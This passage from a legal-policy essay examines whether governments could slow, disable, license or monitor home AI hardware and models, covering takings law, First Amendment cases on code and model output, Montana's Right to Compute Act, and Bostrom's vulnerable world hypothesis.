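If the government ordered the update, the owner would probably have to rely on the *Penn Central* test and would probably lose. The owner reasonably expected full speed, but a 27% loss is small by the standards of these cases. In 1915 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Los Angeles brickmaker whose land had fallen in value from $800,000 to $60,000 when the city banned brickmaking there.

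The owner might argue instead that a forced update is a physical invasion, like the cable boxes in *Loretto*. But the Court also said in that case that a state could require landlords to install smoke detectors. An update that only adds a speed limit is more like a smoke detector. One that gave officials continuing access to the machine would be closer to the cable box, or to the organisers' visits in *Cedar Point*.

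If a card is **switched off entirely**, it is worth only scrap, and its owner has the strongest legal claim of the three. A signal that permanently stops a card leaves the owner in nearly the same position as an order to destroy it, and Smith has held that an order to destroy property can be a taking. The owner also has less left than the traders in *Andrus*, who could still enjoy looking at their feathers. A court that followed the Maryland ruling might still refuse payment because the owner kept the card.

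Even an owner who won in court would receive only the card's market value when it stopped working, here $1,500. Smith notes that courts do not compensate owners for business losses that follow from a taking, so a freelance video editor who lost a month's work would get no more than someone who wasn't using the card.

If the shutdown were temporary, a court that saw it as a physical taking could award payment for the time lost and could also order the authority to turn the card back on. After *Cargill*, a court in Utah ordered ATF to return one man's bump stock (New Civil Liberties Alliance, *District Court Orders ATF to Return NCLA Client's Bump Stock*, 2024). People who had destroyed their bump stocks could only ask for money.

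### European law

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. It distinguishes depriving people of property from controlling how they use it. A state that deprives someone of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. When a state controls use, the lack of payment is only one factor in whether it has struck a fair balance between the owner and the public.

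A European court would almost certainly treat a mandatory slowdown as a control on use. Switching the card off looks more like deprivation, but a court might still treat it as a control on use. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), British authorities seized and destroyed copies of a book for schoolchildren that a court had found obscene. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the publisher had permanently lost the books, but still applied the rule on controlling use. States can also choose to compensate owners, as Britain did for those who handed in their guns when it banned most handguns in 1997.

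### Property that endangers other people

The best reply to the property objection is that owners have always held their property subject to rules against endangering others. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban making alcohol without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it upheld a Virginia law that required people to cut down red cedars near apple orchards. The cedars were valuable to their owners but carried a fungus that ruined apples, and the state paid nothing for the lost trees.

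Maryland relied on this principle when it asked the Supreme Court not to review its ban on bump stocks. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2021) argued that a state need not pay when it uses its power to protect public safety. The federal government later withdrew that argument in the bump-stock cases, but this does not settle the matter for chips, because ATF had acted without valid authority from Congress. Smith cited *Mugler* for the point that the police power belongs to the legislature. A law that Congress passed to disable dangerous hardware would be easier to defend.

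The reply works less well for a home graphics card than for a cedar. A cedar near an orchard could spread the fungus whatever its owner intended, while a card is dangerous only if someone uses it for a harmful purpose. If ten people among 10 million owners would try to use their cards for mass murder, a general shutdown would disable 999,999 harmless cards for every dangerous one. Honoré's ban on harmful use applies to those ten people, but it does not justify depriving the other owners of harmless uses.

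A supporter of the shutdown could answer that the size of the possible harm matters as well as its frequency. Nearly all bump-stock owners were harmless too, and ten attempts at mass murder might do far more harm than a fungus that damages apples. If disabling every card were the only way to prevent those deaths, few people would think property rights should prevent it.

But if disabling chips makes everyone safer, the public has a reason to pay the owners. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court explained that compensation stops the government from making a few people bear burdens that the whole public should fairly share. Taxpayers can reasonably buy the cards from the gamers and film editors who would lose them. The judges in *McCutchen* also saw a difficulty with excusing payment whenever a measure protects the public. The Constitution requires payment for takings that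 serve a public use, and the Supreme Court has defined public use as broadly as the police power, so exempting every use of that power would leave few takings that require compensation.

Courts avoid this difficulty partly by exempting long-established limits on property, such as the rule against creating a nuisance. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* raises the question of whether only limits that existed in 1789 count as long-established. If so, a ban on running certain AI models could not qualify by itself, and the government would have to show that the ban applied an older rule against endangering neighbours. This would be easier to show for a data centre training a model that its own tests had found dangerous than for a gaming card whose owner had done nothing wrong.

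## Whether running an AI model is protected expression

A government that loses a property case can usually keep its rule by compensating the owner, but compensation cannot save a rule that violates the First Amendment. Owners of personal computers therefore have good reason to argue that using an AI model is a form of expression.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a student downloads them, asks the model questions at home and posts an essay based on its answers. The developer claims a right to publish. The student claims a right to receive information when downloading the weights, a right to read and think in private when running the model, and a right to speak when posting the essay. Posting the essay is the easy case, because it is the student's speech whatever tool helped to write it. Likewise, the First Amendment would not protect a fraudulent email, whether a person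 or a model wrote it. The law is much less settled on publishing, downloading and running a model.

### When computer code counts as speech

Courts first faced the question in the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software and counted posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he did, and at first also claimed control over his academic paper about the program.

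In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code, the text that programmers write and read before a computer translates it into machine instructions. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and rejected the government's argument that code loses protection because it can also operate a machine. But they added that much software is surely not expressive, and they left open whether machine instructions count as speech and how strictly courts should review rules on code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

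Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people cannot read. The court also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh the right to share it. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules.

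The government's side won in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs so that people can copy them. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that banned Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it. The judges reasoned that a program can act at the click of a mouse, unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a cook reads it. They found that the law behind the order targeted what DeCSS did, regardless of any ideas it conveyed. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which did not require the government to show that punishing only the people who copied films would have been inadequate.

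Calling code speech therefore brings the First Amendment into the case without deciding who wins.

### Publishing weights

These rulings fit weights less well than source code. The *Bernstein* judges relied on people writing source code for other people to read. Nobody can read 31 billion numbers, but researchers study weights, and publishing them lets others test a developer's scientific claims. A court that followed *Corley* would probably accept that publication has some expressive value, then ask whether the government was targeting the ideas or what the weights do.

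It is hard to say whether banning a language model restricts content or a capability, because the model's function is to produce sentences. If Congress banned a model because it can explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer would say that Congress was censoring content, which calls for strict scrutiny. The government would say that it was restricting a capability, as with DeCSS, and that the explanation does not exist until a user asks for it. The government's argument is stronger for a model that can break into computers by itself than for one that only answers questions.

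An existing federal law avoids some of this difficulty. Under that law, teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction is a crime if the teacher intends or knows that the student will use the information for a violent crime. But a developer who publishes a model's weights usually knows nothing about any one downloader's plans, so the law would rarely apply to publication.

### Making a company write code

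The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech by default, but they are more lenient when a business has to disclose uncontroversial facts that are not too burdensome to report.

Lu uses this distinction to assess monitoring rules for cloud companies. She thinks the government could require a company to report facts it already records, such as a customer's name or the amount of computing power a training run used. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report models that could help with malicious activity. That kind of duty is harder to defend because the company would have to form an opinion about what a model can do and which uses are malicious. A court might treat that opinion as compelled speech and apply a stricter test.

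Lu objects most strongly to an order to write decryption tools. Cloud companies promise customers that nobody else can read their encrypted data, so a company that built such a tool would contradict its own public position. She argues that a mandate affecting every customer would probably fail strict scrutiny, because only a few customers might be training dangerous models. Those few could also add their own encryption or split a large job into smaller ones.

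Her conclusion depends on treating the decryption code as a message. Some scholars consider such code purely functional, and a court that followed *Corley* might apply only intermediate scrutiny. The argument may also be too broad. Carmakers have to write software to meet emissions rules, for example, and few people would call that compelled speech.

Lu's argument also protects cloud companies more directly than people at home. If the law required graphics cards to report what they run, the manufacturer would have to write the software, and the owner would not have to say anything. The owner would do better to object that the report is an unreasonable search.

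### Why licensing looks like censorship

A prior restraint stops expression before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because officials can silence someone without proving any harm, and others may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the officials. The classic example is licensing, which England required for printed books until 1695.

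The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed for this reason. Officials could refuse a licence for any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision. The judges relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, which requires a short fixed deadline and prompt court review. *Freedman* also requires the censor to go to court and prove its case, though judges disagree about whether this requirement applies to every kind of licence.

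A law that required approval before a developer could publish a model's weights would raise the same problem. Congress could reduce the problem by setting precise safety standards and a deadline for decisions, and by letting developers appeal to a court.

A permit to buy a fast graphics card looks less like censorship than the encryption rules do. The Ninth Circuit contrasted those rules with building permits. An official might misuse a building permit against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but opportunities for such misuse are too rare for a court to strike down the whole system in advance. A permit that someone needs only once, when buying a card, is similar. Requiring a new licence for a chip every week would create far more opportunities for misuse, so a court might be more suspicious of that requirement. Requiring a licence to load a particular model would be even more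 like licensing books.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Courts recognise a narrow national-security exception to the rule against prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which concerned a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a judge found that an article about the hydrogen bomb met this test.

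Howard Morland had explained how the bomb works in an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. He said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous once someone selects and combines them. It could make the same argument about a language model that turns scattered scientific papers into a usable plan.

In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but that it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could later be corrected, while wrongly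 allowing it could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren called this difference a "disparity of risk".

The secret came out despite the injunction. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed it, and newspapers printed the letter even though the Department of Energy had classified it. Another newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret. The government then dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

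*Progressive* is a weak precedent, because no higher court endorsed Warren's reasoning and he relied on a law about nuclear weapons data that has no equivalent for AI models. But a dangerous AI model might present a stronger case for restriction in one respect, because making a pathogen might require only a small laboratory, while a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base. Warren mentioned a brief from the Federation of American Scientists suggesting that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

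The disparity-of-risk test is incomplete because it compares how bad the two mistakes would be but not how likely each one is, so a government could always win by describing a large enough disaster. An injunction is also more useful against one magazine with an unpublished article than against a developer whose weights thousands of people have already copied.

### Downloading a Chinese model

On 29 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that might have made downloading the model a crime. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment.

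The bill does not define "importation" or mention downloading, and it leaves the details to the Commerce Department. TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit individual Americans from downloading models such as R1. This is a natural reading, because the bill's definition of technology includes software, which people mostly obtain over the internet. But someone who downloaded a Chinese model from an American website could argue that whoever put it there was the importer.

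Anyone who wilfully broke the import ban would face the U.S. Code's penalties for export-control violations, which are up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties would apply even if the violation wasn't wilful. The bill does not ban possessing or running a model, so someone who had downloaded R1 before the ban took effect could apparently keep using it.

The ban would reach well beyond DeepSeek to other models from Chinese companies, such as GLM, Kimi and Qwen. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, add that the bill defines AI so broadly that it covers all existing software. They also point out that engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed code to PyTorch and NumPy, two free tools that AI developers use worldwide. Even someone running an American model at home might therefore break the law by installing an update.

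A downloader could rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which protected Americans' right to receive foreign ideas. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The government would probably reply with the Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. That decision depended heavily on the data TikTok collected about Americans. Senator Hawley's office similarly called DeepSeek "data-harvesting" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. That worry applies to DeepSeek's online service but not to a downloaded copy of R1 run offline.

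Gupta and Reddie expected the bill to fail without major changes. In July 2026 it was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*.

### Running a model in private

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film in a desk drawer. The First Amendment does not protect the sale of obscene material, but the Supreme Court overturned the man's conviction for possessing it. The Court held that the state has no business telling people what they may read or watch in their own homes. Someone who asks a local model questions and keeps the answers private could make a similar claim.

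The Court limited *Stanley* in a footnote. States could still ban the possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods, and the Court gave no opinion on a federal law against keeping defence information that could injure the United States. A government would argue that a model able to design weapons should be treated like guns or defence secrets. In 1973 the Court held that Congress could ban the import of obscene films even for private use. *Stanley* may therefore help someone who already has a model more than someone who wants to download one.

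In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban the private possession of sexual images of children. It reasoned that Ohio was protecting children, whereas Georgia, in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), had tried to control a man's private thoughts. Making the images had harmed the children in them, and offenders could use the images to lure other children. A ban on dangerous AI models would also aim to protect other people. But in 2002 the Court refused to extend this reasoning to images made without any real child, and held that the government cannot ban speech merely because it might encourage crime later. Training a language model does not ordinarily involve a crime like the abuse of those children, so the government would have to justify a ban by predicting misuse.

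In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin applied *Stanley* to a man accused of using an AI image generator to make obscene pictures of children. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures but let the charge of producing them proceed, and the government appealed. Under this approach, *Stanley* would give more protection to keeping a model's output at home than to running the model to create it.

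### Whether a model's output is speech

Character.AI raised this question after a mother sued it in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with one of the company's chatbots. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

Conway refused in May 2025, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to JD Supra's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025). She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand decisions to an AI tool. But Conway said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it,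 the Free Speech Center reported. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her order.

Groups on both sides of the wider debate filed briefs in the case. TLPC (2025), a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model's output is not speech because it comes from statistical methods and lacks human intent. It pointed out that copyright law also denies protection to works without a human author. FIRE, a free-speech group, responded to Conway's ruling by arguing that she had broken with an established tradition of First Amendment protection.

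Elon Musk's company xAI made a broader claim in a Colorado lawsuit in spring 2026, telling a federal court that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's outputs are protected speech.

Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, accuse AI companies of claiming that AI output is speech when a government regulates it, but blaming the machine or the user when it causes harm. They argue that the First Amendment protects people's expressive choices, and that words no person chose are a product. Under their proposal, a company that builds or deploys an automated system would be liable for its outputs "unless a human adopts the output as their own".

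### What this means for the user

This argument weakens a company's claim to protection more than a home user's. Stanger and Schneier say that rights belong to people, and the home user is a person. If the student in the earlier example edits a model's answer and posts it as an essay, the student has adopted the words, can claim the ordinary protection for speech, and bears the ordinary responsibility for it.

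The user's claim is weaker before anyone adopts the answer, because the user chose the question but not the reply. Stanger and Schneier would presumably treat an unread answer as a product. But a reader's rights do not always depend on the author's. In *Lamont*, Americans had a right to receive propaganda even though foreign governments have no First Amendment rights. Conway similarly recognised the rights of Character.AI's users without deciding that the chatbot's output was speech. A user can therefore claim a right to read a model's answers even if the model has no rights.

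This reasoning does not cover everything a model does. Stanger and Schneier note that when an AI agent breaks into a server, it is acting, not speaking. A home user who runs such an agent has no better free-speech claim than someone who breaks in by hand.

Their liability rule could still affect home users indirectly. Read literally, it would make the developer of an open-weight model liable for answers the model produces on a stranger's computer. Developers might stop publishing weights to avoid that risk, which would leave users with fewer models to run at home even though they kept their right to read a model's output.

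## State laws that create a right to compute

In April 2025, Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which limits how far the state and its local governments may restrict computing. It was the first state law of its kind. The legislature acted without waiting for courts to decide whether the First Amendment protects running a model at home, which may take years.

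### What the Act protects

The legislature found that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression "also embody" a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computers. In the preamble, it explains that it acted because state and federal governments were increasingly proposing "far-reaching restrictions" on private computing. It also notes that technology industry leaders think some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. A government could quote that line in court to defend a restriction.

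The Act covers "computational resources", meaning any digital or analog tool, system or infrastructure that helps people compute, or store, send or use information. This includes gaming cards and data centres and, read literally, abacuses and paper notebooks. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a household gets the same protection as a company with 100,000 AI chips.

Under the Act, any restriction on private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording comes from strict scrutiny. Courts would otherwise apply rational basis review to most rules on data centres or graphics cards, so the Act moves the burden of proof from the owner to the government.

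The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people from anyone who knowingly spreads harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending nuisances that data centres create, such as noise

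Other interests can also count. Under the bill's first version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), only interests in public health or safety counted, so the legislature made restrictions somewhat easier to justify before passing the bill. The legislature also deleted "fee" from the list of government actions the Act covers, which gives a city an argument that it can still charge data centres special fees.

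"For lawful purposes" is one of two phrases in the Act that are likely to cause disputes. If it meant whatever is legal at the moment, a city could escape the test by banning an activity and then calling it unlawful. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the Act with almost no effect.

The other describes a restriction as something "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". An owner would read this to mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, while a city would read it as a condition, requiring the owner to prove an infringement first. On the city's reading, the Act would add little to the rights Montanans already had.

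### The shutdown requirement that the legislature removed

Montana's Right to Compute Act, as enacted, does not require a shutdown mechanism for AI that controls critical infrastructure, although Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* reported that it did. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) also lists the bill under a title that mentions shutdowns.

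The first version of the Act would have required anyone using AI to run a power station, for example, to be able to disable the AI's control and return the plant to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a fallback plan every year. The legislature removed these requirements. An operator now has to write only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, after deploying the system, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to write one. Even the original duty had little in common with remote disabling of chips, because the operator would have controlled the switch.

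### Whom the Act binds

The Act applies to the state, its counties and cities, and "any branch" of state or local government. As written, that includes the legislature, but an ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from changing the law. If Montana's legislators passed a law in 2029 requiring licenses for graphics cards, a court would normally apply that law over the Act because it would be newer and more specific. Legislators could also repeal the Act.

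The finding that the constitution already contains a right to compute does not bind later legislatures, because courts decide what a constitution means. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed with the finding, the right would bind them, but through the constitution rather than the statute.

The Act does not bind Congress, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. By its own terms, the Act also does not attempt to displace federal law. The main proposals for governing frontier AI and tracking chips are federal, so the Act would not protect Montanans from them.

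In practice, the Act mainly restrains cities, counties and state agencies. The Montana Legislature's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) places it in a chapter of the state code called "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property".

### Imitators in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, promotes a *Right to Compute Act* that is nearly identical to Montana's law. ALEC's version omits Montana's section on critical infrastructure but still lists risk policies for such infrastructure as a compelling interest. This suggests that ALEC adapted Montana's law rather than the reverse.

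New Hampshire considered a stronger measure, an amendment to the state constitution that would have bound later legislatures. The wording, that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", had no exceptions, so courts would have had to create them. A House committee voted 17–0 against the amendment in November 2025, according to Plural Policy's *CACR 6* (2025), and the House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

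An ordinary New Hampshire bill modelled on Montana's Act got further. The House Commerce and Consumer Affairs Committee backed it 15–0 and the full House passed it in March 2026, but in May the Senate sent it to interim study instead of passing it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The bill would also have protected privacy, according to its text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). Montana's Act does not mention privacy.

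The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind local governments and state agencies, but its definition of an agency expressly excludes the legislature. The bill otherwise borrows heavily from Montana, including an apparent misprint in the number of an international AI standard. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August.

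Legislators introduced similar bills in South Carolina and Virginia. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, Montana was still the only state to have enacted such a law.

### The first disputes are about data centres

Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, Montana. Residents worried about water and energy prices, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any such project. County officials did not know whether the Act let them regulate it. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair said (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

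In October 2026, Missoula's city council adopted an ordinance to stop data centres from expanding within the city and broadened its definition of a data centre to close what staff called a "loophole", according to Weiss (2026) in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*.

A local company, CubCloud AI, sued the city on 4 November. The company says the rules stop it from expanding and serve no compelling interest (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Its lawyers are from the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group. One of them, Dave Roland, argued that a blanket restriction that covers CubCloud cannot be narrowly tailored to prevent noise, light or pollution.

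The text of the Act gives CubCloud a good argument. A city can prevent nuisances from data centres, but it could do so by limiting noise and light, which is less restrictive than a ban. Missoula's best reply may be that zoning controls where a company puts its computers, not whether it can own or use them. If a court agreed, the Act would have little effect on land-use rules, which are the main way local governments control data centres.

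### Arguments for and against the right

Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, imagine a state that requires families to get permission before running a powerful server or AI model at home. They think governments should punish harmful conduct, such as fraud, and leave computing capacity alone. They answer the objection that constitutions already protect owners by saying that legislatures often need to spell out an implied right once a new technology becomes a target for regulation.

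Supporters of right-to-compute laws cite California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that would have imposed duties based partly on computing power. They concede that its thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but they fear it would have made lower thresholds easier to adopt later.

In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, stresses that officials should have to prove each new rule is necessary, so that citizens need not prove a technology is lawful. According to ALEC, state legislatures enacted more than 100 laws on AI and related technologies in 2025. ALEC Action also says the right is not a loophole for AI companies, because governments could still act against scams, illegal deepfakes and nuisances from data centres.

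Shifting the burden of proof would help a home user if a city or agency passed a careless rule. It would help a data-centre company at least as much, since local governments have far more reason to regulate data centres than home computing.

Leslie Zellers is a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state limits on local power. She told Route Fifty that "corporate special interests" were trying to secure their data centres and sell AI products without limits. The Montana disputes support her claim about data centres, though they are a biased sample. No Montana city seems to have tried to regulate home graphics cards, so their owners have not needed the Act's protection.

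Another criticism is that no past abuse prompted the law. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Montana passes Right to Compute act (2025)* (bilsbie, 2026) asked what a Montanan had ever been killed or arrested for trying to do with a computer. The Act's preamble mentions only proposed restrictions. A legislature can reasonably protect people before an abuse happens, but without an example it is hard to tell what protection they need. The encryption rules of the 1990s are an example, but they were federal, so a state law like Montana's would not have stopped them.

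Critics also question the comparison with constitutional rights. Free speech needs special protection largely because majorities dislike some speakers, but a company that can afford a data centre can usually afford lobbyists to defend its interests. The right to compute also looks weakest where its holders are least popular, because most of the Act's examples of compelling interests, such as fraud and deepfakes, are things voters already want to regulate.

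This criticism is persuasive about data centres but much less so about someone who runs an uncensored model at home. Such people are few and many of their neighbours might disapprove, so they are the sort of minority that constitutional rights exist to protect. An ordinary statute protects them badly because the majority can repeal it. New Hampshire's failed constitutional amendment would have protected them better. A law limited to personal machines would also avoid most of the objections about corporate interests.

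### A register of data centres

Suppose a Montana agency required anyone with more than 10,000 AI chips at one site to register. Owners would give their name, address, chip count and an emergency contact, and could then run any lawful program.

The agency would first argue that the Act does not apply, because the Act covers only measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of a computer, and a registered data centre can do everything it did before. The company would answer that it cannot lawfully operate until it registers, and that the Act's list of government actions includes conditions and permits. A court could accept either argument.

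If the Act did apply, the agency would need a compelling interest. None of the Act's four examples of one fits well, but the list is open, so the agency could rely on public safety. It would need evidence of how the register helped, perhaps by letting officials find the owner quickly after a serious incident. A short form is probably close to the least restrictive measure, unless officials could get the same facts from existing records.

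The register would probably survive a legal challenge. Its chances would fall if officials could refuse registration at their discretion, or if the threshold were low enough to include a university laboratory. If the legislature itself created the register, the Act would not block it.

### Monitoring software on home graphics cards

Suppose the agency instead required every home graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory to run a program that reported which AI models its owner loaded. The agency could again argue that the card still works as before. But the owner could use the card lawfully only with the program installed, which is much more of a condition on use than filling in a form is. The owner could also point out that the Act protects the ability to "privately" use a computer, but this argument is weaker because the word probably means use by a private person, not use in secret.

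Preventing mass murder is an interest of the highest order, but the rule would almost certainly fail because the agency would struggle to show that the program was "demonstrably necessary". A determined person could alter the model so that the program failed to recognise it, buy a card without the program in Idaho, or rent chips in another state. The rule would also reach every owner of a fast card, including people who only play games, even though police can already get a warrant to search a suspect's computer.

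The result would be different if the legislature passed the same rule, because the Act cannot bind the legislature. The legislature is also the more likely source of such a rule, since an agency would probably need a new statute before it could monitor people's homes. The owner would do better to rely on Article II, section 10 of Montana's constitution, which binds the legislature and forbids the state to infringe individual privacy without showing a compelling interest. If Congress imposed the monitoring, neither the Act nor the state constitution would help, and the owner would have to rely on the US Constitution.

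## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for preventive surveillance

If monitoring every home computer were the only way to prevent mass murder on a huge scale, most of the objections so far would look weak. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known argument that universal surveillance might one day be necessary. Bostrom writes about technology in general and mentions AI mainly as a tool for watching people and as something rival powers might race to build, but his argument is easy to apply to an AI model that anyone can download.

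### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

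Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and someone else would have made the discovery anyway. If the government had banned nuclear physics, people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Nor could the government have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live with paid informants, police raids and constant monitoring. In the pessimistic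 version, society collapses.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means a world like today's, with three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
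- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. With 8.2 billion people alive, 15% is 1.23 billion. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

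He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| Type-2b | Many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | A much worse form of global warming |
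| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Watching individuals is central only to addressing Type-1 vulnerabilities. A government that monitored all its citizens could still launch a nuclear war, and Bostrom notes that strong control at home may have made past wars bloodier. Officials don't need to watch polluters minute by minute, since they can penalise them afterwards. The case for monitoring home computers therefore depends on whether a model running on one could create a Type-1 vulnerability.

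### Why deterrence fails

The threat of punishment works only on people who care what happens to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would not care, because of ideology, delusion, curiosity or a desire for revenge. In a population of 8.2 billion, one in a million is about 8,200 people. To reach the 15% threshold, each would have to kill 150,000 people on average, a little more than most estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima.

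If police stopped 99% of these attackers, 82 would still succeed. At 150,000 deaths each, they would kill about 12 million people, which is horrifying but only 1% of the death toll Bostrom counts as devastation. Policing has to be closer to perfect when one person can do more harm. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, stopping 8,199 of 8,200 attackers would not be enough.

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, and he offers no data for it. The right number probably also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare. Anyone in a passing rage could make a weapon that takes an afternoon, but one that takes a year would require the attacker to stay determined, organised and undetected throughout.

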